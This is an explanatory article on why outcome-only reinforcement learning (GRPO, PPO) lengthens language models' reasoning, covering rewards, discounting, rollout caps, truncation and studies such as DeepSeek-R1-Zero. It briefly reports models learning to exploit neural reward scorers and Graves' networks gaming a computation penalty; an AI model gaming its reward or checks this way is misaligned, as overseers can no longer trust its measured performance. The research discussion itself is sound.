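# Why rewarding only correct answers pushes language models to use all their thinking time

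## How models are trained on correct answers, and what limits their thinking

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its reasoning, often at great length, before it answers. The reasoning is ordinary text that can include false starts, checks and corrections. Developers build these models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training procedure makes high-scoring attempts more likely to recur. In mathematics and programming, the score usually depends on whether the final answer is right, not on how much reasoning came before it. The length does matter to the model's users, because reasoning takes time and money, and some tasks have deadlines.

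### Thinking text and its price

Language models write in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. At each step, the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token, appends it, and repeats the process. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), gives two ways for this to end: the model produces a special end-of-sequence token, or the response reaches a maximum length. Unless the response reaches that maximum, the model's own behaviour determines when it ends, whereas in a board game the rules determine when an episode ends. The software draws the end-of-sequence token in the same way as any other, so training can make stopping more or less probable at any given point.

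Formatting separates a model's thinking from its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning models, gives a typical template in which the prompt tells the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Commercial services often hide the reasoning from the user. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models*, hidden reasoning tokens still take up room in the context window (the total amount of text the model can handle at once) and appear on the bill. In an example from an answer on the company's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token reply are billed as about 3,300 output tokens, so roughly nine tenths of the charge is for text the user doesn't see.

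Longer responses also take more time. Models generate tokens one after another, so a response of 2,000 tokens needs forty times as many steps as a response of 50. Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) list slower responses alongside computing cost as a major drawback of reasoning models in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. Much of this time and computation looks avoidable, since Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that these models frequently produce thousands of reasoning tokens on problems that need far fewer.

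### What the reward covers

A trainer gives an outcome reward once, at the end of a response, based on whether the final answer is correct. DeepSeek used this kind of reward to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples first. For math problems, a simple program compared the final answer with the known solution. For programming problems, the trainer ran the code against test cases. DeepSeek also gave an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning inside its tags, but didn't otherwise constrain the reasoning.

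DeepSeek's researchers deliberately based the reward on whether the final answer was correct. They suspected that human ideas of good reasoning might limit the model. They also avoided using a second neural network to score answers, because they had seen models learn to exploit such networks during large-scale training. Checking an answer against a known one takes little computation and is hard to exploit.

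The alternative is a process reward, which scores each step of the reasoning. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from the same company, tried both kinds because a single score at the end may give too little guidance on a complex problem. Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off. Step-level scores give the model more to learn from, but someone has to define a good step, and each added component gives the model something else to exploit. An outcome reward offers less to exploit, but it can reward a response that reached the right answer for the wrong reasons. It also doesn't penalize a correct response for doing far more work than the problem required.

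### One step of training

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a training method that DeepSeek then used for R1-Zero. GRPO scores each response relative to other responses to the same problem.

At the start of each training step, the trainer has the current model answer a problem several times. Each complete response is called a rollout. The software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the rollouts differ in approach and length, and some contain mistakes. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 per step, and ran 10,400 steps, for a total of more than five million rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per problem. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that groups of this size are common with GRPO because the method evaluates each response only by comparing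 it with the others in its group.

Next the checker gives each rollout its reward, typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. The trainer then turns rewards into advantages. A rollout's advantage is how much better or worse it scored than a baseline, and in GRPO the baseline is the group's own average:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

R_i is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation are computed over all rewards in the group. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) both still give the formula in this form.

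In a hypothetical example, a model must find the remainder when 7 to the power 100 is divided by 5 (it is 1), and the trainer samples four rollouts of at most 2,000 tokens each.

| Rollout | Length in tokens | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 2 | 0 | −0.58 |
| B | 900 | 1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| C | 450 | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 2,000 | none, cut off | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.433. Rollout B therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Dividing by n − 1 in the standard deviation would give 1.5 and −0.5 instead, which changes only the size of the update.) The advantages sum to zero, so a rare success gets a large positive advantage and each failure gets a small negative one. If three of the four rollouts had been correct,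 each correct one would get +0.58 and the one failure would get −1.73.

The advantage calculation doesn't use the length column. If rollout A had also reached the right answer in its 300 tokens, the mean reward and the standard deviation would both be 0.5, and A and B would each get an advantage of +1, even though B used three times as many tokens.

In the last step, the trainer updates the model's weights to make a rollout's tokens more probable in their context if its advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative. Under an outcome reward, every token in a rollout carries the same advantage. If B used 500 of its 900 tokens on a failed approach before finding the pattern in the powers of 7, the update makes those 500 tokens more probable along with the ones that found the pattern. Training can separate the useful tokens from the padding only over many rollouts, and only to the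 extent that the padding affects how often the answer is correct.

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one batch can move the model. It compares each token's new probability with its old one and stops giving credit for further movement once the ratio leaves a set range. The *DeepSeekMath* version also averages over the tokens within each rollout, which affects response length separately from the reward.

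If the rollouts in a group are all right or all wrong, they all get the same reward. Each reward then equals the group's mean, so the advantages are zero and, as Lee and colleagues point out, the gradient vanishes. The model therefore learns only from problems that it solves in some rollouts but not in others.

GRPO simplifies an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate at each token how much reward is still to come, and uses that estimate as its baseline. GRPO uses the group average instead.

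Both methods often include a KL penalty, a term that penalises the model for moving away from the behaviour of a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. The penalty's strength varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient at 0.04, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of openly released reasoning models, dropped the term because it held back progress late in training. When the penalty is weak or absent, little besides the reward preserves the model's earlier habits.

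### Why fifty tokens earn as much as two thousand

A discount factor, which is standard in reinforcement learning, would make the length of a response matter. The factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. If a response of T tokens earns a single reward R at its end, that reward is worth γ^(T−1) × R at the first token. With γ at 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer would be worth about 0.95 after 50 tokens and about 0.14 after 2,000, which would give the model a strong incentive to be brief.

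When the discount factor γ is 1, a short correct answer and a long one are both worth exactly 1. This means, as Lee and colleagues point out, that a model receives the same reward for a correct answer of 50 tokens as for one of 2,000. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1 and that developers rarely try other values. The setting is mathematically sound because every response ends, so the sum of rewards stays finite.

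Reinforcement learning does not require an undiscounted reward. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared models trained with the usual undiscounted reward to models trained with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. On GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, discounting shortened responses by an average of 22% for Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct and 13% for Llama 3 8B-Instruct, without significantly changing either model's accuracy. Lower values of γ shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy, which is roughly what one would expect when the reward for a slow solution shrinks enough that a quick guess can match it on average.

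### Three limits that share a name

If the reward does not penalize length, some other limit has to stop a long response. People often use "the budget" to mean any of several such limits, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

A stated budget is a limit given to the model as text, such as a line in the prompt that allows 1,000 tokens or five minutes. The model can exceed it without consequence unless a developer has built the limit into the reward or the software.

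A rollout cap is the maximum length of a response during training. Developers set one mainly because long responses take a lot of computing power, and the prompt doesn't have to mention it. Caps have grown from 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath* to 32,768 in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which moved to 65,536 partway through training. Smaller caps remain common where computing power is limited. *PAEC* (2026), a paper on a variant of this kind of training, used 3,072 tokens for that reason.

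Another limit applies at deployment, when someone uses the finished model. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, describes a hard limit on total output, including thinking tokens. Some Claude models also accept a separate thinking budget, but the page calls this "a target rather than a strict cap", and the model may stop well short of it. Anthropic's *extended thinking models* shows that on newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the service rejects a manual thinking budget and leaves the amount of thinking to the model. OpenAI offers a setting with several effort levels, where lower effort favours speed and fewer tokens.

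All of these limits can apply to one model, each with a different value. A developer might train it under a cap of 32,768 tokens and put it into service with a ceiling of 8,000, and a user might then ask for an answer within 1,000. Reaching the cap during training changes the model's weights, whereas reaching the ceiling in service only ends the response, possibly before any answer has appeared.

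### What happens at the cap

Rollout D in the table ran into the cap. Such a truncated response has no final answer to check, so in the usual arrangement it scores zero, just like a wrong one. The Skywork report describes exactly this: a truncated response gets an accuracy reward of 0 and, typically, a negative advantage, even if it would have been correct with more room. (Under DeepSeek's scheme it would presumably lose the format reward too, if the cut came before the closing tag.)

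Truncation can affect a large share of the training data. About 40% of responses were truncated when Skywork began training its 7-billion-parameter mathematics model under a cap of about 8,000 tokens. In *PAEC*, roughly 10% were truncated at the start of training.

Some training systems handle truncation differently. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, gives truncated responses a punitive reward by default, but warns that this can punish sound reasoning for being long. It therefore tried leaving these responses out of the update, and also tried a penalty that grows as a response nears the cap. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) also compared giving truncated responses a negative reward with leaving them out. A truncated response that is left out of the update does not train the model to finish sooner.

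In the common setup, a correct answer earns the same reward at any length up to the cap, and a response still unfinished at the cap earns nothing.

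## Why paying only for correctness favours longer thinking

An outcome reward doesn't penalise extra tokens, so whether it lengthens a model's thinking depends on how further thinking changes the model's chance of being right. Formally, each point in a response is a choice between answering now and continuing, and deciding when to answer is an optimal stopping problem. *OS-Pruner* (2026), which describes an add-on that cuts reasoning short, uses the same framing but includes a penalty for extra tokens. After each step, the model continues only if the expected improvement in its answer outweighs that penalty.

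### The choice between answering and going on

Divide the thinking into steps, numbered from 1 up to the cap, and define four quantities:

- q(t) is the chance that the model is right if it answers at step t.
- h_t is the chance that it stops at step t, given that it has got that far.
- S_t is the chance that it gets that far, which is (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_(t−1)).
- V_(t+1) is the chance that it ends up right if it goes on past step t and then behaves as it currently does.

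A model that has reached step t will be right with probability

V_t = h_t q(t) + (1 − h_t) V_(t+1)

Let J be the average reward over all rollouts. It consists of what the model earns by stopping before step t, plus S_t × V_t. A small change in h_t has no effect on the earlier earnings, on S_t or on V_(t+1), so its whole effect comes through the formula for V_t:

dJ/dh_t = S_t [q(t) − V_(t+1)]

Training therefore makes the model more likely to stop at step t if answering there is better than continuing, and less likely if it is worse. The factor S_t gives little weight to steps the model rarely reaches.

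GRPO estimates this difference by sampling. Rollouts that stopped at step t push h_t up or down according to how they scored against the group's average, and rollouts that went on push it the other way according to how they scored. The group average enters both sides and cancels, which leaves q(t) − V_(t+1). (GRPO also rescales the result by the spread of rewards, and its original version by response length, so real updates depart somewhat from this ideal.)

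If q never falls as thinking continues and the model always answers by the cap, then V_(t+1) is a weighted average of later values of q, none of which is below q(t). The bracket is therefore zero or negative at every step before the cap. The reward never pushes the chance of stopping up at those steps, and it pushes the chance down wherever the model would gain accuracy by continuing. This push weakens as stopping at step t becomes rare, because few rollouts then supply the comparison, so a small chance of stopping there can persist for a long time.

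The formula doesn't include a stated budget because the reward doesn't depend on one. Suppose the prompt asks for an answer by step 10 and the model usually complies. If thinking past step 10 would make it more accurate, q(10) is below V_11, and training lowers the chance that it stops there. Training therefore weakens the habit of keeping to the limit, even though nobody set out to penalise it. Singh's *Interoception*, a 2026 course report on arithmetic puzzles with a time limit, similarly explains that more time only helps correctness on a search task, so nothing preserves pacing when timing isn't rewarded.

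### Ten per cent at a time

In a hypothetical example, a model thinks in blocks of a few hundred tokens, up to a maximum of 32 blocks. Each block has a 0.1 chance of solving the problem, regardless of the earlier blocks, and the model never loses a solution it has found. The chance of being right after n blocks is therefore 1 − 0.9^n.

If the model can't tell whether it has solved a problem, it can only choose how many blocks to think for before answering. It solves 65.1% of problems with ten blocks and 87.8% with twenty. The thirty-second block adds only about 0.4 percentage points, but an outcome reward doesn't penalise extra thinking, so the best policy is to use all 32 blocks and solve 96.6%.

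A penalty for each block of thinking changes this. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and each block subtracts 0.02, the sixteenth block is just worth using because it adds 0.0206 to the chance of success, but the seventeenth isn't because it adds only 0.0185. A discount factor below 1 has a similar effect, because each further block shrinks the eventual reward by a fixed proportion.

| Price of thinking | Blocks before answering | Problems solved |
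|---|---|---|
| None | 32 (the cap) | 96.6% |
| 0.02 per block | 16 | 81.5% |
| Discount factor of 0.98 per block | 17 | 83.3% |

A model that recognises its own solution can instead think until it succeeds and then answer. It still solves 96.6% of problems under the 32-block cap, but uses only about 9.7 blocks on average. A penalty of 0.02 per block wouldn't make it give up early, because until it has a solution, each block has a 0.1 chance of success, which gives an expected reward five times the penalty.

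The outcome reward therefore encourages a model to search until it solves the problem. If the model recognises its solution and won't lose it, it gets the same reward whether it answers at once or first writes another twenty blocks of filler, so it has no incentive to stop promptly. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) describes a model that derived the correct answer within 500 tokens and then produced 452 redundant ones before it ended its reasoning.

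A model usually can't be certain that its answer is right. If the answer has a 95% chance of being correct, and another thousand tokens of checking would raise that to 96%, the model gets a higher expected reward by checking, even though a reader may find the checking excessive.

A good stopping rule must therefore depend on what the model has worked out so far. *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) states formally that, when reasoning is penalised, the optimal rule is to stop exactly when the model is in a state where stopping is worth at least as much as continuing. At the same step, the model may do better to answer in one state and keep reasoning in another, in which case no fixed length suits both.

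### Putting a price on thinking

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes the idea of weighing the benefit of more thinking against the computation it uses from work by Russell and Wefald in 1991. They defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in an agent's choice of action, minus a penalty for the computation used. A rational agent keeps performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then acts. Without the penalty, an ideal reasoner has no reason to stop while further thought might change its answer, because more information never makes its choices worse on average.

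Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran into the same thing in an older kind of network. His networks could take a variable number of internal steps before each output, and a "halting unit" determined when they had taken enough. Graves wrote that a network with no limit on its steps would "ponder" for as long as it could, since putting off a prediction also puts off the risk of a mistake. (He stated this without testing it. His search over penalties on the synthetic tasks went down to 0.0001 but not to zero.)

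To address this, he added a ponder cost, the amount of computation multiplied by a time penalty τ, to the training loss. The gradient on the halting unit then resembles the one derived above. It depends on how the network's intermediate state and output differ from its final ones, and it includes a constant push of size τ towards halting.

One of his tests was parity, in which the network sees up to 64 values at once and must determine whether the number of ones is odd. Networks without the extra steps were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With extra steps and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. Across all his experiments, the networks settled at far fewer steps than the hard limit, which was usually 100, so even a small penalty was enough to limit how long they computed.

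Graves found that behaviour was quite sensitive to τ and saw no obvious way to choose a good value. *PonderNet* (2021), which describes a successor method, lists this sensitivity among the reasons for a new approach. The way the penalty is calculated can also cause problems. When Graves penalised the expected number of steps under the halting probabilities, some networks put most of that probability on the first step, which kept the penalty low. They then did the main computation at a later step and made its outputs large enough to dominate the result.

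### Costs and discounts for reasoning models

Training can discourage a reasoning model from thinking longer than it needs to by using a penalty per token or a discount factor. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* treats such a penalty, when small, as equivalent to discounting, and both do put accuracy first when the penalty or discount is small enough. But the penalty also applies to thinking that ends in a wrong answer, while a discount has no effect there because it only shrinks a reward the model has earned.

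The difference between a fixed penalty and a discount matters most on hard problems. Suppose each block in the example had a 0.01 chance of success instead of 0.1. A penalty of 0.02 per block would then exceed the expected gain from thinking, so the best policy would be to answer immediately. With a discount factor of 0.98 per block, the best policy would still be to think up to the 32-block cap, which solves 27.5% of such problems.

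Fatemi and colleagues object that step penalties may lead a model to end its response early to limit the total penalty, and that no single penalty suits problems that need very different amounts of work. They prefer discounting but note that it shortens the effective horizon. If the reasoning a problem needs extends beyond that horizon, the reward at the end hardly counts and accuracy may suffer. They recommend adjusting a different PPO setting instead.

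*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* answers the worry about accuracy with a theorem. Let p be a policy's chance of success and L the average length of its successful responses. When γ is close to 1, the discounted reward is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

The term in L is then so small that it can only break ties. For any finite set of policies, if γ is below 1 but close enough to it, the best policy has the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful responses.

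How close to 1 the discount factor must be depends on the problem. In the worked example, it would have to be above about 0.996 per block to keep the full 96.6% accuracy. The model that can't recognise its solutions would then use all 32 blocks, as it did without discounting. Discounting saves tokens without reducing accuracy only when the extra tokens weren't improving it.

The experiments suggest that many of the reasoning tokens were unnecessary. The researchers multiplied the reward for correctness by γ once for every reasoning token, but didn't discount the final answer or the format reward. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K fell by about half a point to a point, and the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long integers. On MATH, a set of harder problems, discounting cut Qwen2.5 7B-Instruct's average response from 491 tokens to 385, while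 accuracy went from 64.8% to 64.6%. On the AMC 2023 competition, the average response of Microsoft's Phi-4 fell from 1,134 tokens to 716, and its accuracy rose from 51% to 61%. On olympiad problems, its average response fell from 1,060 tokens to 708, and it lost about one point of accuracy.

For these results, the researchers chose the discounted run with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted run's accuracy in training, for each model and dataset. They also warn of collapse, in which a model changes too fast, learns to stop early and loses its ability to reason, and they used a KL penalty to slow the change. The main experiments capped responses at 4,096 tokens or fewer. The shortened horizon would be a more serious concern over the tens of thousands of tokens that some reasoning models use.

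Another possibility is to train one model with several discount factors. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests that reasoning models may need discounting and proposes pairing each factor with an instruction, from "Work as quickly as possible" for a heavy discount to "Take as much time as needed" for a light one. The instruction would then reflect how strongly extra thinking reduces the model's reward.

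### When the pressure fades or reverses

The argument that an outcome reward favours longer thinking assumes that accuracy never falls with more thought and that the model always answers by the cap. Both assumptions can fail, and even where they hold, more thinking may not raise accuracy any further.

If accuracy has levelled off, q(t) equals V_(t+1) and the gradient is zero. The reward then doesn't push response length in either direction, but length can still change for other reasons, such as a KL penalty or the way the loss formula weights long responses. Fatemi and colleagues offer a competing explanation to the one given here, in which the loss formula is the main reason responses get longer during training.

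If further thinking does harm, rewarding only correctness favours stopping sooner. Fatemi and colleagues describe dead ends, states from which the model is unlikely to reach the right answer, such as endless repetition or a complete detour. Suppose each further block in the worked example has a 2% chance of permanently spoiling a solution the model has already found. For the model that can't recognise success, accuracy now peaks at 68.3% after 19 blocks and falls to 61.2% by block 32. An outcome reward with no length penalty would then favour stopping at 19 blocks. A model that recognises its solution also gains by answering promptly, since every extra block risks losing a reward it would otherwise be sure to get.

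In the same paper, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 attempted 500 problems from MATH. Its correct responses averaged 3,518 tokens and its incorrect ones 11,519. This gap is weak evidence that length causes errors. Hard problems produce both long responses and wrong ones, so the gap could appear even if every extra token helped.

Truncation also pushes a model to stop, because a cut-off response scores zero, which lowers V_(t+1) for a model that doesn't reliably finish. In the original example, answering after 24 blocks is right 92.0% of the time, and continuing can raise that to 96.6% at most. If continuing carries more than about a 5% risk of being cut off, answering after 24 blocks is better. A cap can therefore train a model to finish before reaching it, but gives the model no reason to finish much earlier.

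### Tasks on which longer thinking does harm

Comparing several attempts at the same question gives better evidence of whether q falls than comparing right answers with wrong ones across questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find cases where accuracy fell as thinking got longer. In one setup, they used the prompt or the model's settings to ask for different amounts of thinking. In another, they let the model decide how long to think, sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest and computed accuracy at each rank.

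The simplest task mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2, but the prompt also contains one to five irrelevant mathematical statements as distractors. Models were nearly perfect with little or no reasoning. As Claude Opus 4 thought for longer, its accuracy fell from almost 100% to between 85% and 90% in both arrangements. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest. In their reasoning text, models considered the simple answer and then went back to the distractors.

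The decline did not appear in every model or task. OpenAI's o3 was more stable on this task, and it became more accurate when told to think for longer on a version with Python snippets as distractors. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell steeply only when the model set its own reasoning length, so its responses may have grown long because they had already gone wrong. That explanation fits Claude Opus 4 less well, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers varied the requested amount of thinking.

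Gema and colleagues also found that models kept their high accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks, including GSM8K, as they reasoned for longer. An outcome reward can teach a model to stop early only on the problems it trains on. If those are ordinary mathematics problems, where extra thought does no harm, the reward won't correct a habit of overthinking trick questions.

### An optimal length among trained models

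In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, under a cap of about 16,000 tokens. Some runs rewarded only correctness, and others added incentives for brevity of varying strength. The resulting versions of each model differed mainly in how long they thought. The researchers compared these versions on four mathematics benchmarks and, for one model, on programming problems as well.

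In many of the comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or declined. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, a difficult American school competition. The best version got 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version trained for correctness alone got 19.5% with more than 12,000.

Nohara and colleagues checked whether longer responses scored worse only because the test cut them off. They doubled the 1.5-billion-parameter model's test limit from 32,000 tokens to 64,000, and longer responses still scored worse. Most of the responses that had exceeded the smaller limit also exceeded the larger one.

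On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, however, accuracy kept rising with length for two of the models, from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B. Nohara and colleagues think it plausible that even the longest-thinking versions of these models hadn't reached the length at which accuracy starts to fall on problems this hard. For Qwen3-1.7B, the version without a length penalty also matched or slightly beat the best penalised one on the other mathematics benchmarks. An optimal length, where one exists, evidently depends on both the model and the problems.

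When the researchers sampled each problem many times, the most common answer was right on more and more problems as thinking length increased, even where the accuracy of individual responses had stopped rising or begun to fall. Individual responses also varied more as thinking got longer. Longer thinking could therefore still help someone who takes a majority vote over many responses after it has begun to hurt someone who reads only one. An outcome reward scores each response separately, so the added variation lowers the average reward.

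This is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the stopping argument. On AIME 2024, the correctness-only run on Qwen3-4B-Base ended up with longer and less accurate responses than a run whose reward also favoured brevity. If accuracy on the training problems followed the same curve, the reward should have been pushing towards shorter responses well before 12,000 tokens. Perhaps the extra length still improved accuracy on the training problems but not on the test problems, or perhaps something besides the reward was making the responses longer.

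## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and four unsolvable problems: why responses lengthen in training

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the standard example of a model whose responses grew longer as it trained. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 and published the work in *Nature* that September. Its reward depended only on the final answer and the format, so the length of a response didn't directly affect it.

### What changed in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

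During training, the model's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. (An early summary, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), gives the final average as 71.0%, but the current version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives 77.9%.) The later gains came mostly on hard problems. On MATH, which rates its problems from 1 to 5 in difficulty, accuracy at levels 1 to 3 reached 90–95% early and stayed there, while accuracy at level 5 rose from about 55% to about 90%.

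Average response length on the training problems rose steadily over the same steps. *DeepSeek-R1* plots this rise and describes the model as generating hundreds to thousands of tokens. The researchers also counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end. Longer responses have room for more of every word, so the count may partly reflect the growth in length. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

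DeepSeek's researchers attributed the longer thinking solely to the model's own adaptation, and concluded that the right incentives were enough for it to develop advanced strategies without being taught them. But at step 8,200 they also doubled the rollout cap to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. A higher cap raises the average length even if the model behaves exactly as before, because responses that the old cap would have cut off can continue. It can also raise accuracy, since some of those responses go on to reach an answer.

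A single training run can't show whether the steady growth before step 8,200 came from the reward, from the loss formula that turns rewards into updates, or from the way training reinforces useful and useless tokens alike. Smaller experiments test these possibilities more directly.

### When longer responses are right more often

If long responses are correct more often than short ones, training on correct responses makes long ones more common. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in a case simple enough to follow exactly. They trained small language models from scratch on parity, the task Graves had used. In their version, the model sees 50 values, each +1 or −1, and must give their product.

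A quarter of the training examples were long and showed the running product after each value. The rest gave only the answer. The models learned the long method easily, because each step only multiplies two numbers. They couldn't learn to produce the answer in a single step, so their short responses were guesses that were right half the time. They also gave long and short responses in the same proportions as the training data. With a share p of long responses, they were right with probability (1 + p)/2, or 62.5% of the time when p was 0.25.

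When a model always chose its most probable next token, it gave short answers and did no better than chance. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning. Accuracy on the same test rose to 100% after very little further training, and responses grew from 1 token to 50.

The arithmetic is clearest for STaR, a simple method that keeps the correct responses and trains the model on them. If every long response is correct and half of the short ones are, the share of long responses among the correct ones is

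p′ = p / [p + (1 − p)/2] = 2p / (1 + p)

The odds of a long response double each round, so if 25% of responses are long at the start, the share rises to 40% after one round, then 57%, then 73%. Once the share passes one third, the model also gives long responses when it always picks the most probable token, which is why accuracy measured that way rises suddenly. A model that starts at 5% passes one third within four rounds. Tsilivis and colleagues proved this for a simplified linear model, with a reward that checked the whole working. In their experiments, GRPO produced the same growth with a reward for the final answer alone.

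Smaller differences in accuracy compound in the same way. If long responses are right with probability a and short ones with probability b, each round multiplies the odds of a long response by a/b. Suppose long responses are right 66% of the time and short ones 60%. A 25% share of long responses would grow to about 46% in ten rounds, provided the model reproduces the mix it trains on. If a is smaller than b, the same reward makes responses shorter.

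Tsilivis and colleagues saw similar growth in more realistic settings. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K problems of which only 5% included the reasoning. GRPO then quickly raised the model's accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned with reasoning in every example, and its responses lengthened. Accuracy and length kept growing after that. The researchers suspect that this later growth drew on the model's pre-training data.

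This explanation requires the model to produce good long reasoning at least occasionally before reinforcement learning begins. When only 10% of the seven-digit multiplication examples included worked steps, the models never learned the long method, and reinforcement learning couldn't help them. R1-Zero probably met this requirement. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model had seen a great deal of reasoning text in pre-training, so it could generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

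It also predicts that growth should stop once extra length no longer helps. In the parity task, responses stopped growing at 50 tokens because the working was 50 tokens long. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports a similar plateau in reinforcement learning for very long writing tasks. Thinking length settled at a level that was enough for good text, where further planning brought little benefit and took up room in the context window. The paper contrasts this with mathematics, where it says reasoning can expand almost without limit.

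### Four problems the model never solved

Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on four olympiad problems, with the context limited to 20,000 tokens. They chose problems that the model had failed to solve in many attempts. Every response earned −0.5, their reward for a wrong answer in the required format, so longer responses couldn't earn more. Responses nevertheless got longer during training, while the policy loss, the quantity that training minimises, fell.

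Since every response got the same reward, training couldn't have favoured the longer ones for being right. Fatemi and colleagues traced the growth to the way PPO calculates advantages. PPO's value model gives an estimate V(s_t), at each token, of the reward still to come. With a discount factor of 1, the error in that estimate at step t is

δ_t = r_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

where r_t is zero until the last token. A technique called generalized advantage estimation (GAE) then adds up the errors from each token to the end, and gives less weight to distant ones:

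A_t = δ_t + λδ_(t+1) + λ²δ_(t+2) + …

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a common choice is 0.95. Suppose the value model's estimates barely change during the response. Then the only large error comes at the end, when the reward arrives. Call it R, the reward minus the last estimate. A token k places before the end gets an advantage of about λ^k × R. In a long response, these advantages add up to about R/(1 − λ), however many tokens there are. PPO averages over the T tokens and reverses the sign, which gives

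average loss ≈ −R / [T(1 − λ)]

With λ at 0.95 and R at −0.5, the average loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Wrong answers therefore have a lower loss when they are longer. When R is positive, the loss is negative, and shorter responses have the lower loss. At λ = 1, the main term is −R at any length, but errors in the value model's estimates build up as responses get longer, so Fatemi and colleagues recommend keeping λ below 1.

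They call the link between falling loss and growing length direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. The link is weaker evidence than that, because the formula makes the loss shrink whenever responses get longer, whatever the cause. The optimiser also can only change token probabilities, so it can't set the response length T directly.

The mechanism is clearer from the individual advantages. If the model ends a wrong response now, the end-of-sequence token gets the full penalty R. If it writes k more tokens first, the decision to continue gets only λ^k × R. With λ at 0.95, a delay of 100 tokens cuts the penalty on that decision to less than 1% of R, which gives the model an incentive to delay. Graves described much the same incentive in his networks.

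The incentive to delay depends on the value model being wrong. If the value model learned to predict −0.5 every time, R would be zero and the incentive would disappear. The theorem's assumption that R always has the same sign as the reward excludes this case.

GRPO behaves differently on unsolved problems because its advantages are all zero. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO on four olympiad problems, its responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. They think the KL penalty was responsible, because it was the only training signal left and short responses incur less of it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, so penalties on problems the model never solved can't explain why its responses grew. DeepSeek's researchers suggest that PPO may hold length down. PPO usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at every token, so longer responses lose more.

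### Dividing by the length of a response

GRPO may have another bias on problems that the model solves only some of the time. Its original formula divides each rollout's total by the number of tokens in the rollout. In the first section's table, rollouts A and D both failed and got an advantage of −0.58 each. A has 300 tokens, so each token gets a weight of about −0.0019. D has 2,000, so each gets about −0.0003. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Among correct answers, the bias favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets more reinforcement.

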